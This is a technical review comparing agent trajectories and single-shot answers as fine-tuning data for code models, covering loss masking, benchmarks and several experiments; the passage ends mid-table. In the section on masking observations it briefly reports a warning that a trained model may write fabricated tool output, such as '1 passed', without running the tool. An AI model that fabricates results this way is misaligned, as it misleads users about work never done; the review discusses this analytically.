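# Multi-turn agent trajectories versus single-shot solutions as fine-tuning data for code language models

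## What the two kinds of training record contain

A code language model is a neural network that writes programs by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Its developers first train it on a large body of text and source code, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example responses. Often a stronger model, called the teacher, wrote those responses, and the model in training is called the student. Preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, uses the same kinds of record.

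A single-shot training example contains one coding task and one finished answer, with no intermediate steps. A trajectory records an agent's full attempt at a task, including its written reasoning, its actions and the environment's output, in order, until it submits its answer. The agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and read the results.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls SFT on long teacher trajectories the dominant way to train open software-engineering agents. That doesn't show that trajectories are better training data than single-shot solutions, and they cost much more to produce. Public repositories already hold thousands of fixes that can serve as single-shot answers, whereas a trajectory requires a working copy of the software and a teacher to work in it. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam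 and colleagues, 2026) describes generating such records as prohibitively expensive because each task needs a fresh environment and many rounds of interaction.

### One bug in both formats

The following bug is made up, and so is the repository. A small catalogue program has a function that works out how many pages a list of items needs. A user files this issue:

> `page_count` drops the last page. Ten items at 4 per page should give 3 pages, but `page_count(10, 4)` returns 2, so the last two items never appear.

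The single-shot pair consists of that issue and a patch, which lists the lines to delete and the lines to add:

```diff
--- a/catalog/paging.py
+++ b/catalog/paging.py
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def page_count(n_items, per_page):
-    return n_items // per_page
+    return (n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

The patch is about 65 tokens long, and the student model trains on all of them. The issue adds about 45 tokens, which the model receives only as input.

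The trajectory starts from the same issue, but the agent takes seven turns to reach the fix. A turn is one model response (a thought plus an action) and the observation that follows it. Token counts here are rounded.

| Turn | Thought and action (trained on) | Tokens | Observation (only read) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find where page_count is defined. `grep -rn "def page_count" .` | 15 | `./catalog/paging.py:1:def page_count(n_items, per_page):` | 15 |
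| 2 | Read the function. `cat catalog/paging.py` | 10 | The two lines of the function | 15 |
| 3 | Floor division drops the remainder, so add one page. Edit: `n_items // per_page` becomes `n_items // per_page + 1` | 30 | File edited. | 5 |
| 4 | Run the existing tests. `pytest -q tests/test_paging.py` | 15 | `assert page_count(8, 4) == 2` fails with `3 == 2`; 1 failed | 25 |
| 5 | Exact multiples now get an extra page. Round up instead. Edit: the expression becomes `(n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page` | 40 | File edited. | 5 |
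| 6 | Test again, and try the reported case. `pytest`, then a one-line script that prints `page_count(10, 4)` | 40 | 1 passed; 3 | 5 |
| 7 | Both cases are right. `submit` | 5 | (none) | 0 |

Here the student trains on about 155 tokens and reads about 70 tokens of observations in addition to the issue. The corrected expression takes roughly a dozen tokens in either record. Nearly everything else in the trajectory concerns where to look, what to run and how to interpret a failed test. The trajectory also includes the wrong edit in turn 3. The student learns to write that edit just as it learns the right one, and copied mistakes of this kind can compound.

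If the pair's prompt contains only the issue, a student that doesn't know the repository has to guess the path `catalog/paging.py` and the exact text of the old line. Dataset builders therefore often paste the code into the prompt. Pi and colleagues draw on a set of repair prompts in which each problem statement comes with the contents of one or more buggy files. Including the code makes the answer learnable, but the student no longer has to obtain the results of turns 1 and 2 itself. Workflow data use separate single-turn records for finding the file and for writing the edit.

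Real trajectories are much longer than the seven-turn example above. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) sampled 600 trajectories from a public collection of 207,489, covering two scaffolds and two models. Across the scaffold-model combinations, the median length ranged from 60 to 134 turns and the median observation from 118 to 286 tokens. In about 67% of turns, the agent read files or ran commands, and in 30% it edited something, close to the example's two edits in seven turns.

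### The training loss

Write x for the task, y for the answer, and p(y | x) for the probability that the student assigns to the answer given the task. SFT on a single-shot pair adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

The loss is near zero when the student already assigns the answer y a probability close to one, and large when it assigns y a low probability. Since y is a string of tokens, the logarithm is a sum with one term per token, each term being the log-probability of that token given the task and the tokens before it.

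For a trajectory of T turns, let y_t be the response in turn t, o_t the observation that follows it, and h_t everything before turn t: the task, then y_1, o_1 and so on up to o_{t−1}. The loss is a sum over turns:

$$L_{\text{traj}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid h_t).$$

When T = 1, only the task precedes the first turn, so h_1 = x, the sum has a single term, and the loss reduces to the pair's loss. The two formats therefore share one training objective but differ in the context the model conditions on, which appears to the right of the bar.

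In the page-count example, the pair trains the student to write the rounding-up expression given a complaint about a missing page. The trajectory trains it to write that expression given the complaint, the source file, a first attempt that added one, and a test result of 3 where 2 was expected. Which training is more useful depends on how people will use the student. A model that can never run tests will never be in the situation of turn 5. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes this mismatch between multi-turn training data and users who prefer to get the answer in one turn. It reports a remedy from Ren and colleagues, who append a final turn in which the improved code is written directly from the original question.

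The last term of the trajectory loss rewards the final answer, and all the others reward a good choice of next step. *ACC* (2026) argues that the student therefore never learns to combine evidence scattered over many turns. That seems too strong for code, because the loss on turn 5 is hard to reduce without using both the file from turn 2 and the failure from turn 4. *ACC* itself acknowledges that observations influence training indirectly, through the tokens that follow them.

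Anyone who mixes the two formats also has to choose between summing the loss over a record's trained tokens and dividing that sum by the number of trained tokens. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents for physics problems, divides, so that a long record weighs no more than a short one. With a plain sum, the example trajectory contributes about 2.4 times as many token terms as the pair. Dividing gives the two records equal weight, so each trained token in the pair counts about 2.4 times as much as one in the trajectory.

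### Why observations carry no loss

A loss mask excludes the observations in the table from the sum. It marks each token with 1 if the student trains on predicting it and 0 if the student only reads it. *TriPhysBench* distinguishes a loss mask from an attention mask, which controls what the model can see. Because the loss mask doesn't hide tokens, the student still sees the failed test in full.

The usual argument for masking observations is that the environment writes them, so the agent never has to. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a student trained on tool output learns to generate what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling the tool. In turn 4, that would mean writing "1 passed" without running anything. The training loss keeps falling while this happens, so the usual charts don't show the problem.

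Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of masking observations in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 command-line trajectories in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model with the observations masked and another with observations given the same weight as actions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the 4B models solved 4.5% with masking and 4.4% without, and the 8B models solved 9.2% and 7.9%. Training on the observations did not make performance collapse, though masking may have helped slightly.

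A gap appeared only after a further round of reinforcement learning, in which the models practised on new tasks and received a reward for passing. At 4B, the student trained on observations then scored 7.2%, against 5.6% for the student trained with observations masked. At 8B, it scored lower on a single attempt, 11.0% to 12.3%, but solved more tasks when allowed sixteen attempts, 27.0% to 23.6%. Masking therefore looks like a safe convention for SFT alone, although the reason people give for it is weaker than it sounds.

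A mask can also exclude some of the agent's own turns. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents for hardware design, removes the loss from whole turns if the response is incomplete, the scaffold reports a tool error, or the reasoning is empty or longer than 8,192 tokens. It keeps the loss on turns that cause a compiler or simulation failure, so that the student learns to diagnose the error and recover. Under that rule, the mistaken edit in turn 3 would keep its loss.

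### Long reasoning without an environment

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text is all part of a single response, y_1 in the notation above. It can resemble a trajectory because the model proposes something, revises it, tries a case and starts over, but there is no o_1 for a second response to build on.

A careful reasoner could well catch the page-count mistake without running the code, by trying 8 items at 4 per page, but it would be relying on its own arithmetic and its guess about what the repository's tests expect. The agent in turn 5 has the interpreter's output. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction between two older methods. In Self-Debug, a model explains its code line by line and looks for errors with no outside feedback, while Self-Edit revises code using the results of running it.

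*Geometry of Divergence* (2026), citing work by Cuadron and colleagues, notes that too much deliberation can displace interaction with the environment and lower an agent's success. Still, most trajectories contain reasoning in every turn, so an experiment that compares trajectories with answers alone changes both the reasoning and the interaction in the training data.

### The benchmarks

HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, test whether a model can write short Python functions. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a function's first line and a description of what it should do. MBPP has just under a thousand, each with a brief description and a few tests. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Neither benchmark has a repository to explore, so both suit single-shot answers.

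SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. The model gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch must pass hidden tests that failed before the fix, without breaking tests that already passed. The resolved rate is the share of issues for which the patch meets both conditions.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line inside a container and an end-to-end job, such as compiling a program or training a model. Pi and colleagues used version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own checks. The maintainers now revise the benchmark continuously. Version 4.0 dropped 8 tasks and repaired 19, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number.

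Most of the evidence about repository work comes from SWE-bench Verified, which is now considered less reliable. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark). Often the flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which is evidence that the models had seen them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

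Leaked fixes and broken tests distort a comparison of two training formats less than a ranking of frontier models. If both students start from the same base model, they have seen the same leaked fixes, and neither can do much about a broken test. Some bias can remain, because a memorised patch may well help a student that answers without exploring the repository more than one that would have found the right file anyway.

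Ordinary noise is also a problem because many published improvements are only one to three percentage points. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) ran 78 experimental conditions with three random seeds each and measured standard deviations between 0.5 and 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A controlled comparison of the two formats would use the same tasks, teacher and number of trained tokens for both, include written reasoning in both or neither, and use a test format that favours neither.

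The two kinds of record can easily end up covering different tasks, because most pipelines use rejection sampling, which means they generate many attempts and keep only those that pass a check. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that, in a pool of real Python issues, one teacher model produced no passing trajectory for 70.2% of the issues and another produced none for 64.7%. Developers' own patches exist for all of these issues, so a set of pairs built from those patches would cover the hard problems that the trajectories leave out.

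Using developers' patches for the single-shot examples also changes the teacher from a model to a person. The choice of teacher matters even between models. Shen and colleagues found GLM-4.5-Air a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two score about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The simplest way to keep the teacher the same is to make the single-shot examples from the trajectories, keeping only the issue and the final patch.

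Trained tokens are harder to equalise, because trajectories nearly always contain more of them than pairs do for the same tasks. Adding pairs until the totals match brings in new tasks, so the two datasets no longer cover the same ones. An experimenter can repeat the pairs or collect several different answers to each task, but neither is quite equivalent to having longer records. The best option is probably to report one comparison at equal tasks and another at equal tokens.

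The effect of written reasoning can hide every other difference between the two kinds of record. When Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student's resolved rate fell from 41.0% to 23.0%. The lower figure appears to come from a single run, but an 18-point drop is far larger than noise would explain. Trajectories with thoughts in every turn should therefore be compared with single-shot pairs whose answers also begin with an explanation.

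The test format can favor either student model. A student trained only on finished patches has never written a tool call, so it will lose points on an agent benchmark before its knowledge of code is tested. A test that asks for a patch in one reply puts the trajectory-trained student at a disadvantage, because it can't inspect the code first. Differences between scaffolds matter too. Shen and colleagues report that their agent does significantly worse when small details of tool formatting differ from its training data, and sometimes gets stuck re-checking edits it has already made correctly. The least bad option is to test both students in both formats and publish all four scores.

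## Three experiments that compare the formats directly

Very few experiments train the same model separately on trajectories and on single-shot answers. Three that do so cover related tasks: building 3D scenes with code, solving puzzles with Python, and calling ready-made functions. Trajectories gave better results in the first two. In the third, multi-turn data made the model worse at multi-turn tasks, although that experiment used reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

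### 3D scenes

The best-controlled of the three experiments is in a short appendix to *3DCodeFactory* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about making training data for agents that write 3D code. The agents write for Blender, a 3D modelling program, and Three.js, a JavaScript library that draws 3D scenes in a browser. The researchers built the tasks from ordinary text, such as image-generator prompts, Wikipedia articles and Amazon product descriptions. An image model turned each text into a reference picture. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then wrote a detailed specification to go with the picture and a scoring rubric that the agent never saw. One task asks for a Baroque hall of mirrors with six chandeliers and a mirrored door that swings open when clicked.

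The teacher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, worked in the Claude Code scaffold, where it could run scripts, render the scene and look at the picture. It completed 13,312 attempts at 5,283 tasks, at most six per task. GPT-5.6-Terra scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on up to five measures, including likeness to the reference picture, agreement with the specification and whether the interactive parts worked. An attempt qualified if it reached 0.5 on every measure and 0.6 on average. Wang and colleagues collected two qualifying attempts per task and kept the better one.

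They dropped the 238 tasks that never produced two, which left 5,045 tasks with one trajectory each. This filter removed under 5% of the tasks. The teachers in *From Patches to Trajectories* failed on about two thirds of their Python issues, so far fewer of the hard tasks are lost here.

Wang and colleagues made single-shot pairs from the trajectories for the same 5,045 tasks by deleting everything between the task and the final code, so both datasets have the same tasks and teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on each dataset for one epoch (one pass through the data), with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size.

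The test comes from *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 223 requests for Blender scenes. Half of a model's score is the weighted share of yes-or-no criteria that its scene meets, and the other half is the average of eight ratings of visual quality. The table gives both halves for Qwen3.8-27B and for a version of it that Wang and colleagues trained on randomly chosen, unfiltered trajectories for the same tasks.

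| Training data | Criteria met | Visual quality | Score | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.70 | 48.34 | 53.02 | 85 |
| Pairs | 62.46 | 54.30 | 58.38 | not reported |
| Unfiltered trajectories | 74.27 | 53.45 | 63.86 | 178 |
| Filtered trajectories | 78.43 | 61.83 | 70.13 | 160 |

Filtered trajectories beat pairs by 11.75 points, and pairs beat no training by 5.36. Neither paper measures how much these scores vary from run to run. As a rough gauge, Fang and colleagues got 47.7 for the same untrained Qwen3.8-27B, 5.3 points below the figure in the table. Scores from a single laboratory's setup should differ by less than that, but the pairs' gain is about the same size as this gap and so still looks uncertain. The trajectories' lead over pairs is probably safe.

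The test favours the trajectory student because Fang and colleagues run every model in an agent loop, using either Claude Code or Codex, a similar scaffold, with tools for running Blender and viewing images. A submission without a Blender file scores zero. The pair-trained student evidently coped with the tools, since it did better than the untrained model, but its training may well have weakened its habits as an agent. The turn count missing from the table would have helped in judging this.

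Trajectories beat pairs by 16 points on criteria met and by 7.5 on visual quality, the two halves of the score. According to Wang and colleagues, the untrained model often stops before it has finished building the scene. After training on filtered trajectories, it took nearly twice as many turns and wrote almost three times as many tokens. The student trained on unfiltered trajectories also kept going and met far more criteria than the pair-trained student, but its scenes looked no better. So pairs seem to teach a fair amount about what good scene code looks like, and much of what trajectories add is the habit of working until the scene is finished, which helps an agent but not a model that gets only one reply.

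One epoch also meant different amounts of training in the two arms. Wang and colleagues cut the trajectories into segments that fit the model's context window, and their run took 765 steps of 48 segments each, which works out to about seven segments per trajectory. At the same batch size, the 5,045 pairs would take only about 105 steps.

The number of trained tokens differs by a similar factor, though only a rough estimate is possible. An average trajectory is 1.09 million tokens long, but that includes observations, which are excluded from the loss. On BlenderWorld the same teacher wrote a median of 468,000 tokens per task, which is a reasonable guess for the trained part of a trajectory, though the true figure is a little lower because the loss mask also excludes some faulty turns. For a pair, the loss covers only the final code. The median record in the dataset has 4,270 lines of code,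 or about 56,000 tokens at the 13 tokens per line found in an older collection of Blender scripts. The trajectory arm therefore had around eight times as many trained tokens, and more if the 4,270 lines include drafts that the agent later replaced.

Seven or eight epochs on the pairs would have roughly matched the amount of training, but the model might have started to memorise the programs. Without such a run, it is unclear how much of the 11.75 points comes from the format and how much from more training.

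Deleting the intermediate turns apparently also removed the agent's written reasoning, and removing reasoning alone lowered performance by 18 points in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. A third arm, with pairs that begin with an explanation of the design, would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of interaction.

Despite these gaps, the appendix is much more informative than the paper's main results, which compare the new trajectories with three existing single-turn datasets. Qwen3.8-27B scored between 53.58 and 56.16 on BlenderWorld after fine-tuning on those datasets. The new trajectories beat the weakest of them by 16.55 points, but the pairs made from the same new tasks also beat it by 4.80. A bit under a third of the trajectories' apparent advantage therefore came from different tasks and a different teacher.

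Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on pairs and report the result on one benchmark. The same test would have been interesting on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which scores 7.16 on BlenderWorld before fine-tuning and 57.91 after fine-tuning on trajectories. Existing single-turn datasets raised its score only to between 14 and 18.

### Puzzles with a Python interpreter

*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses older models from 2024, with Qwen2.5 as the student and GPT-4o as the teacher. The tasks are reasoning and planning puzzles of 144 types, with 107 used for training and 37 held out to test whether the training carried over. The student can write up to five Python scripts per question, reading the output of each before continuing. GPT-4o wrote the training trajectories, and Chen and colleagues kept about 6,500 that ended in a correct answer.

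Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B student on the same amount of GPT-4o data in three forms: reasoning in text only, answers in code only, and multi-turn mixtures of text and executed code. The multi-turn student did best, solving 57.6% of new questions from the 107 training types and 57.0% of questions from the 37 unseen types. They give the text-only and code-only scores only in a chart, so the margin is hard to state exactly.

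The code-only data are the closest match to single-shot pairs because the model writes one program, whose output becomes the answer. In one of the paper's examples, more turns let the trained 14B model recover from a failed program. The task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order. The model first writes a depth-first search, which runs into the 60-second time limit. A code-only answer would have ended there, but the model replaces the search with a more efficient algorithm, A*, gets a list of moves, and writes another script to check that the moves reach the goal.

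The multi-turn student also has the interpreter during the test, which raises the question of whether the tool or the training deserves the credit. Scores for the untrained models help with this:

| Unseen puzzle types, % solved | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 18.3 | 32.2 | 44.1 |
| Untrained, one program | 21.8 | 41.5 | 47.0 |
| Untrained, with interpreter | 20.1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
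| Multi-turn SFT, with interpreter | 48.0 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

Without training, every model did slightly worse with the interpreter than when it wrote a single program, so access to the tool helped little until the student had learned to use it. These figures don't show what training on single programs would have achieved, so the rise from 38.1% to 57.0% doesn't measure the benefit of one format over the other.

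The three datasets may also differ in how hard their questions are, even though they have the same number of records. On the question types used for training, GPT-4o solves 52.5% of questions in text and 67.4% with its interpreter. If Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers in all three datasets, the text-only one would have easier questions on average. Some of the multi-turn student's advantage could then come from training on harder puzzles.

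The same problem affects a fourth comparison, on mathematics and factual questions. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used a 32B Qwen2.5 teacher and students from 0.5B to 7B. The teacher generated one solution in each format for 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 maths problems, and the researchers discarded the wrong ones. One set of students trained on text reasoning, and the other on trajectories in which the teacher ran code and searched Wikipedia. With the same training settings, the trajectory students did better at every size, especially on benchmarks that neither set had trained on. The 3B trajectory student outperformed the 7B text student.

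In that experiment, the tools alone account for part of the difference. Without fine-tuning, the teacher averaged 39.5% across the eight benchmarks when it reasoned in text and 46.0% when it worked as an agent. Kang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving some text students retrieved documents, which helped with facts but could hurt with maths. Their full method also lets the trajectory student sample eight candidate actions at each step and keep the one whose result is most consistent, extra computation that the text student doesn't get. On the MATH benchmark, however, the teacher did worse as an agent, falling from 79.2% to 69.2%, and Kang and colleagues had to adjust how it began its reasoning to get better trajectories.

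### Calling functions

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report the negative result in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They tested models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether a model can choose the right function from a list and fill in its arguments. For example, a model asked to convert 50 dollars to euros might have to return `convert(amount=50, source="USD", target="EUR")`. Single-turn questions need one response, while multi-turn questions are conversations in which the model makes calls, reads the results and handles further requests.

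Liu and colleagues built two training sets of about 700 examples each from the same two public collections, one purely single-turn and one purely multi-turn. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-4B on each set for 20 epochs. The model tried each example several times and received a reward when its function calls exactly matched the recorded ones.

| Qwen3-4B | Multi-turn | Single-turn, synthetic | Single-turn, from real users |
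|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.7 ± 0.9 | 88.5 ± 0.6 | 79.3 ± 0.4 |
| Single-turn data | 20.2 ± 0.6 | 89.5 ± 0.5 | 79.9 ± 0.2 |
| Multi-turn data | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 88.6 ± 0.4 | 80.7 ± 0.1 |

Multi-turn training lowered the multi-turn score by 6.8 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues find that changing the test's random seed can move multi-turn scores by up to about 3 points, so the drop is too large to be test noise. But they trained each version only once, so the ranges in the table cover only repeated testing.

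They suggest that the multi-turn data were poor. Mistakes and ambiguities build up over a conversation, and a call recorded as correct early on may have been a bad choice that caused trouble later. They also suspect a mismatch with the benchmark, because the training examples had low text similarity to BFCL's conversations. But that can't explain why multi-turn data did worse than single-turn data, since the similarity was practically the same for both, at 0.063 for multi-turn and 0.065 for single-turn.

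Data quality is the more convincing explanation, partly because Liu and colleagues prepared the two sets differently. They removed single-turn examples that the model already solved in all eight attempts, but used the multi-turn conversations as released. The rewards also differed, so the comparison was looser than the matching sizes and settings suggest. In the single-turn arm, the model also had to write out its thinking in the right format, while in the multi-turn arm only the calls counted.

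A later experiment in the same paper supports the quality explanation. Liu and colleagues prepared 2,600 multi-turn examples from another source, discarding those that a stronger model never solved. Training on them raised the multi-turn score from 37.2 to 39.4, so multi-turn data can help on this benchmark. Before this training, they had raised the score from 22.7 to 37.2 by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The new instructions, including one to stop once the request is complete, changed the score more than any of the training did.

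Function calling is also a weak proxy for programming. The functions already exist, so the model doesn't write a program that it could run and debug. A new turn may bring another request from the user, whereas a coding agent would get a report on its last edit. A reward for matching the recorded call also gives no credit to a different call that would have worked, while tests of code can accept any program that behaves correctly.

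### What each experiment held equal

Measured against the conditions for a fair comparison, all three experiments leave important things uncontrolled:

| | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
| Tasks | Same | Questions may differ | Different |
| Source of answers | Same teacher | Same teacher | Same two collections |
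| Records per arm | 5,045 | About 6,500 | About 700 |
| Trained tokens | About 8 to 1 for trajectories | Not matched | Does not apply |
| Written reasoning | Apparently only in trajectories | Probably in all arms | Reward requires it only in single-turn arm |
| Test | Agent loop | Probably each arm in its own format | Both formats for both arms |
| Multi-turn against single-turn | 11.75 points higher | Higher | 4.3 points lower on multi-turn tasks |

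The results most likely split because some observations reveal the student's mistakes better than others. A render shows that a chandelier is missing, and a timeout shows that a search is too slow. In both cases the student learns to respond to a fault in something it has just made, and it can do so again during the test. BFCL conversations provide fewer such opportunities, since a call that runs without an error may still be the wrong call.

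Filtering probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues discarded failed attempts, as did Chen and colleagues, whereas the multi-turn conversations in the function-calling experiment were unfiltered. But the 3D trajectories were also unfiltered, and they beat the filtered pairs by 5.5 points. The teacher model that produced them was strong, and 82% of its attempts met the minimum on every measure, so the unfiltered data was much cleaner than a collection full of bad calls.

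The negative result is hard to apply to SFT because the training method was different. The reward in the function-calling experiment depended only on whether the calls matched, so the model had to work out how to produce them, whereas SFT would have given it whole responses to copy. With 700 examples and 20 epochs, the model could have become better at reproducing those calls and worse at managing a conversation. An SFT run on the same two datasets would take little compute and would show whether the drop comes from the data or the reward.

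Task length may also be part of the explanation. The 3D trajectories average more than 400 tool calls, and a student model that stops early leaves out half the scene. The first function-calling experiment did not require comparable persistence. If much of what a model learns from trajectories is to keep going, their advantage should grow with task length and nearly disappear on problems that a short function can solve.

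## Short programming problems with execution feedback

The evidence on short problems, where persistence should matter little, mostly dates from 2024 and early 2025 and concerns models that are now well out of date. In most of these experiments, a turn is one complete program followed by the result of running it. The student model never has to search a repository, which makes it easier to see what feedback in the training data adds.

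### OpenCodeInterpreter

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built Code-Feedback, a set of 68,000 coding dialogues, for *OpenCodeInterpreter*. They started with 287,000 questions from four open datasets, had a language model rate the difficulty of each, and kept the hardest 156,000, along with a single-shot answer to each.

They turned these into dialogues in several ways. They packed a few similar questions and their existing answers into one conversation, which gave 16,600 multi-turn dialogues without feedback. For another 51,000, GPT-3.5 wrote a first program, the researchers ran it, and GPT-4 revised it after seeing the output, for up to three rounds. GPT-4 then played a user complaining about, for instance, speed or security, and revised the program again. For 500 code-correction dialogues, GPT-4 wrote faulty code on purpose and repaired it using the error messages. About 500 more dialogues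 came from LeetCode, a site with practice problems, and grouped related problems or different solutions to the same problem.

The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder-6.7B on different parts of this collection, always mixed with single-shot pairs from another dataset. The table gives pass@1, averaged over HumanEval and MBPP. In the feedback column, a model whose program failed received the test results and could revise the program for up to two rounds.

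| Dialogues in the training data | One attempt, % | With feedback, % |
|---|---|---|
| Packed questions | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| Simulated interaction | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| Packed and simulated | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Packed, simulated and code correction | 75.2 | 79.1 |
| All, including LeetCode | 75.1 | 81.9 |

One-shot accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of 75% regardless of which dialogues the student model was trained on. The choice of dialogues made a difference only when the student received a failed result. This is consistent with the trajectory loss, since a one-shot test doesn't include a revision step.

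The rise from 77.5% to 81.9% probably overstates the effect. The largest step, 2.8 points, came with the LeetCode dialogues, which make up less than 1% of the data and contain no error messages. The 51,000 simulated interactions make up most of the dataset but beat the packed questions by only 1.0 point. A lucky training run seems a more likely explanation for the last row.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar result when they varied the ratio of single-shot pairs to dialogues. The 81.9% comes from the run with a 2:1 ratio. The nine other runs in the two experiments scored between 76.4% and 79.1% with feedback, and the student trained on dialogues alone scored lowest. The paper lists that student's average as 71.5%, but its scores on MBPP and a stricter version of MBPP were evidently swapped, since no model can pass more problems under the stricter tests. Training on real feedback therefore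 added perhaps one or two points here, and only when combined with single-shot pairs.

It is also unclear whether a model needs these dialogues to make use of feedback. DeepSeek's own instruction-tuned 6.7B model, trained on unpublished data, rose from 73.5% to 80.2% when it saw its test results, almost the same gain. Magicoder-S-DS, which started from the same base model and was fine-tuned on single-shot pairs, fell from 76.3% to 75.3%. The score shouldn't be able to fall, because a problem solved at the first attempt stays solved. The two scores therefore probably come from different test setups.

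The difference was clearer on follow-up questions from a user. GPT-4 marked answers to ten two-part coding questions out of 10. On the first part, the 33B OpenCodeInterpreter scored 6.8 and DeepSeek's 33B instruction-tuned model scored 6.7. On the second part, OpenCodeInterpreter scored 6.7 and DeepSeek's model scored 4.2. Ten questions are very few, but the benefit again appears after the first turn.

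### Coding and chat after training on CodeAct trajectories

Agent training might also damage other skills. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* with CodeAct, a scaffold in which every action is Python code. Their dataset, CodeActInstruct, has 7,139 trajectories, mostly from GPT-3.5 and early Claude models. Only 647 solve programming problems. The rest cover maths, questions about tables, Wikipedia searches and a simulated household robot.

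The paper describes selecting trajectories in which the agent first makes an error and later corrects it. But its filters kept 7,139 of 7,398 successful runs, or 96.5%. Many searches and robot tasks take several turns without any error, so applying the rule strictly would probably have removed far more. The rule may mostly have removed runs in which every piece of code failed, which the filters also excluded. The paper includes no model trained without the filter, so it can't show that recovered errors make better training data.

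The researchers mixed the trajectories with 69,230 general conversations and single-turn reasoning examples, which made up 84% of the tokens. On types of agent tasks absent from the CodeAct training data, their Llama-2 7B student scored 20.4%. Two other models built on the same base scored lower: AgentLM, trained on a trajectory set called AgentInstruct, scored 6.1%, and FireAct scored 0.3%.

That comparison is weak evidence for the effect of the trajectories themselves. CodeActInstruct is about 3.5 times as large as either rival dataset, and the tests required Python actions, which favours a student trained to write them. A bigger problem is that, in an ablation, a student trained only on the general data scored 15.5%, so about two thirds of the lead over AgentLM remains without any CodeAct trajectories.

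The same ablation is more useful for coding and chat. MT-Bench rates chat answers out of 10.

| Base model and training data | New agent tasks, % | HumanEval, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, general data only | 15.5 | 14.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-2, trajectories only | 15.9 | 19.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-2, both | 20.4 | 18.1 | 7.5 |
| Mistral, general data only | 23.0 | 33.2 | 8.3 |
| Mistral, trajectories only | 13.9 | 27.9 | 2.6 |
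| Mistral, both | 32.4 | 34.7 | 8.2 |

Adding trajectories to the general data did not hurt one-shot coding. HumanEval scores rose by 3.4 and 1.5 points, but those gains amount to about six and two problems and could easily be noise. Chat performance did not suffer either when the general data stayed in the mixture, but training on trajectories alone ruined it. Adding trajectories also hurt some agent skills. On web tasks that use text commands instead of Python, the Llama-2 student's score fell from 36.4% to 25.5%.

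### Budgeting for extra attempts

OpenCodeInterpreter's feedback score and CodeAct's agent tests both allow the model more than one try. A model can also use extra tries without feedback, by writing several programs independently and submitting one that passes the available tests. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent programs is correct is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the tests can identify the correct program, an agent with three turns has to beat 49%, not just 20%, to show that feedback helps.

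*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis et al., 2024) made this comparison on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with 165 in its test set. The model may use each problem's public tests for feedback, and its submission counts as correct if it passes the private tests. OpenCodeInterpreter apparently used the same tests for both purposes, so its feedback could reveal expected answers.

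Their measure, pass n@k, is the chance that at least one of n submitted programs is correct when the model may write k programs in total. Every program counts towards k, whether from a new attempt or a later turn. In every column of the table except the first, the model writes up to three programs and submits one.

| Model | One program | Three independent programs | Three turns | Three turns with reasoning prompts |
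|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
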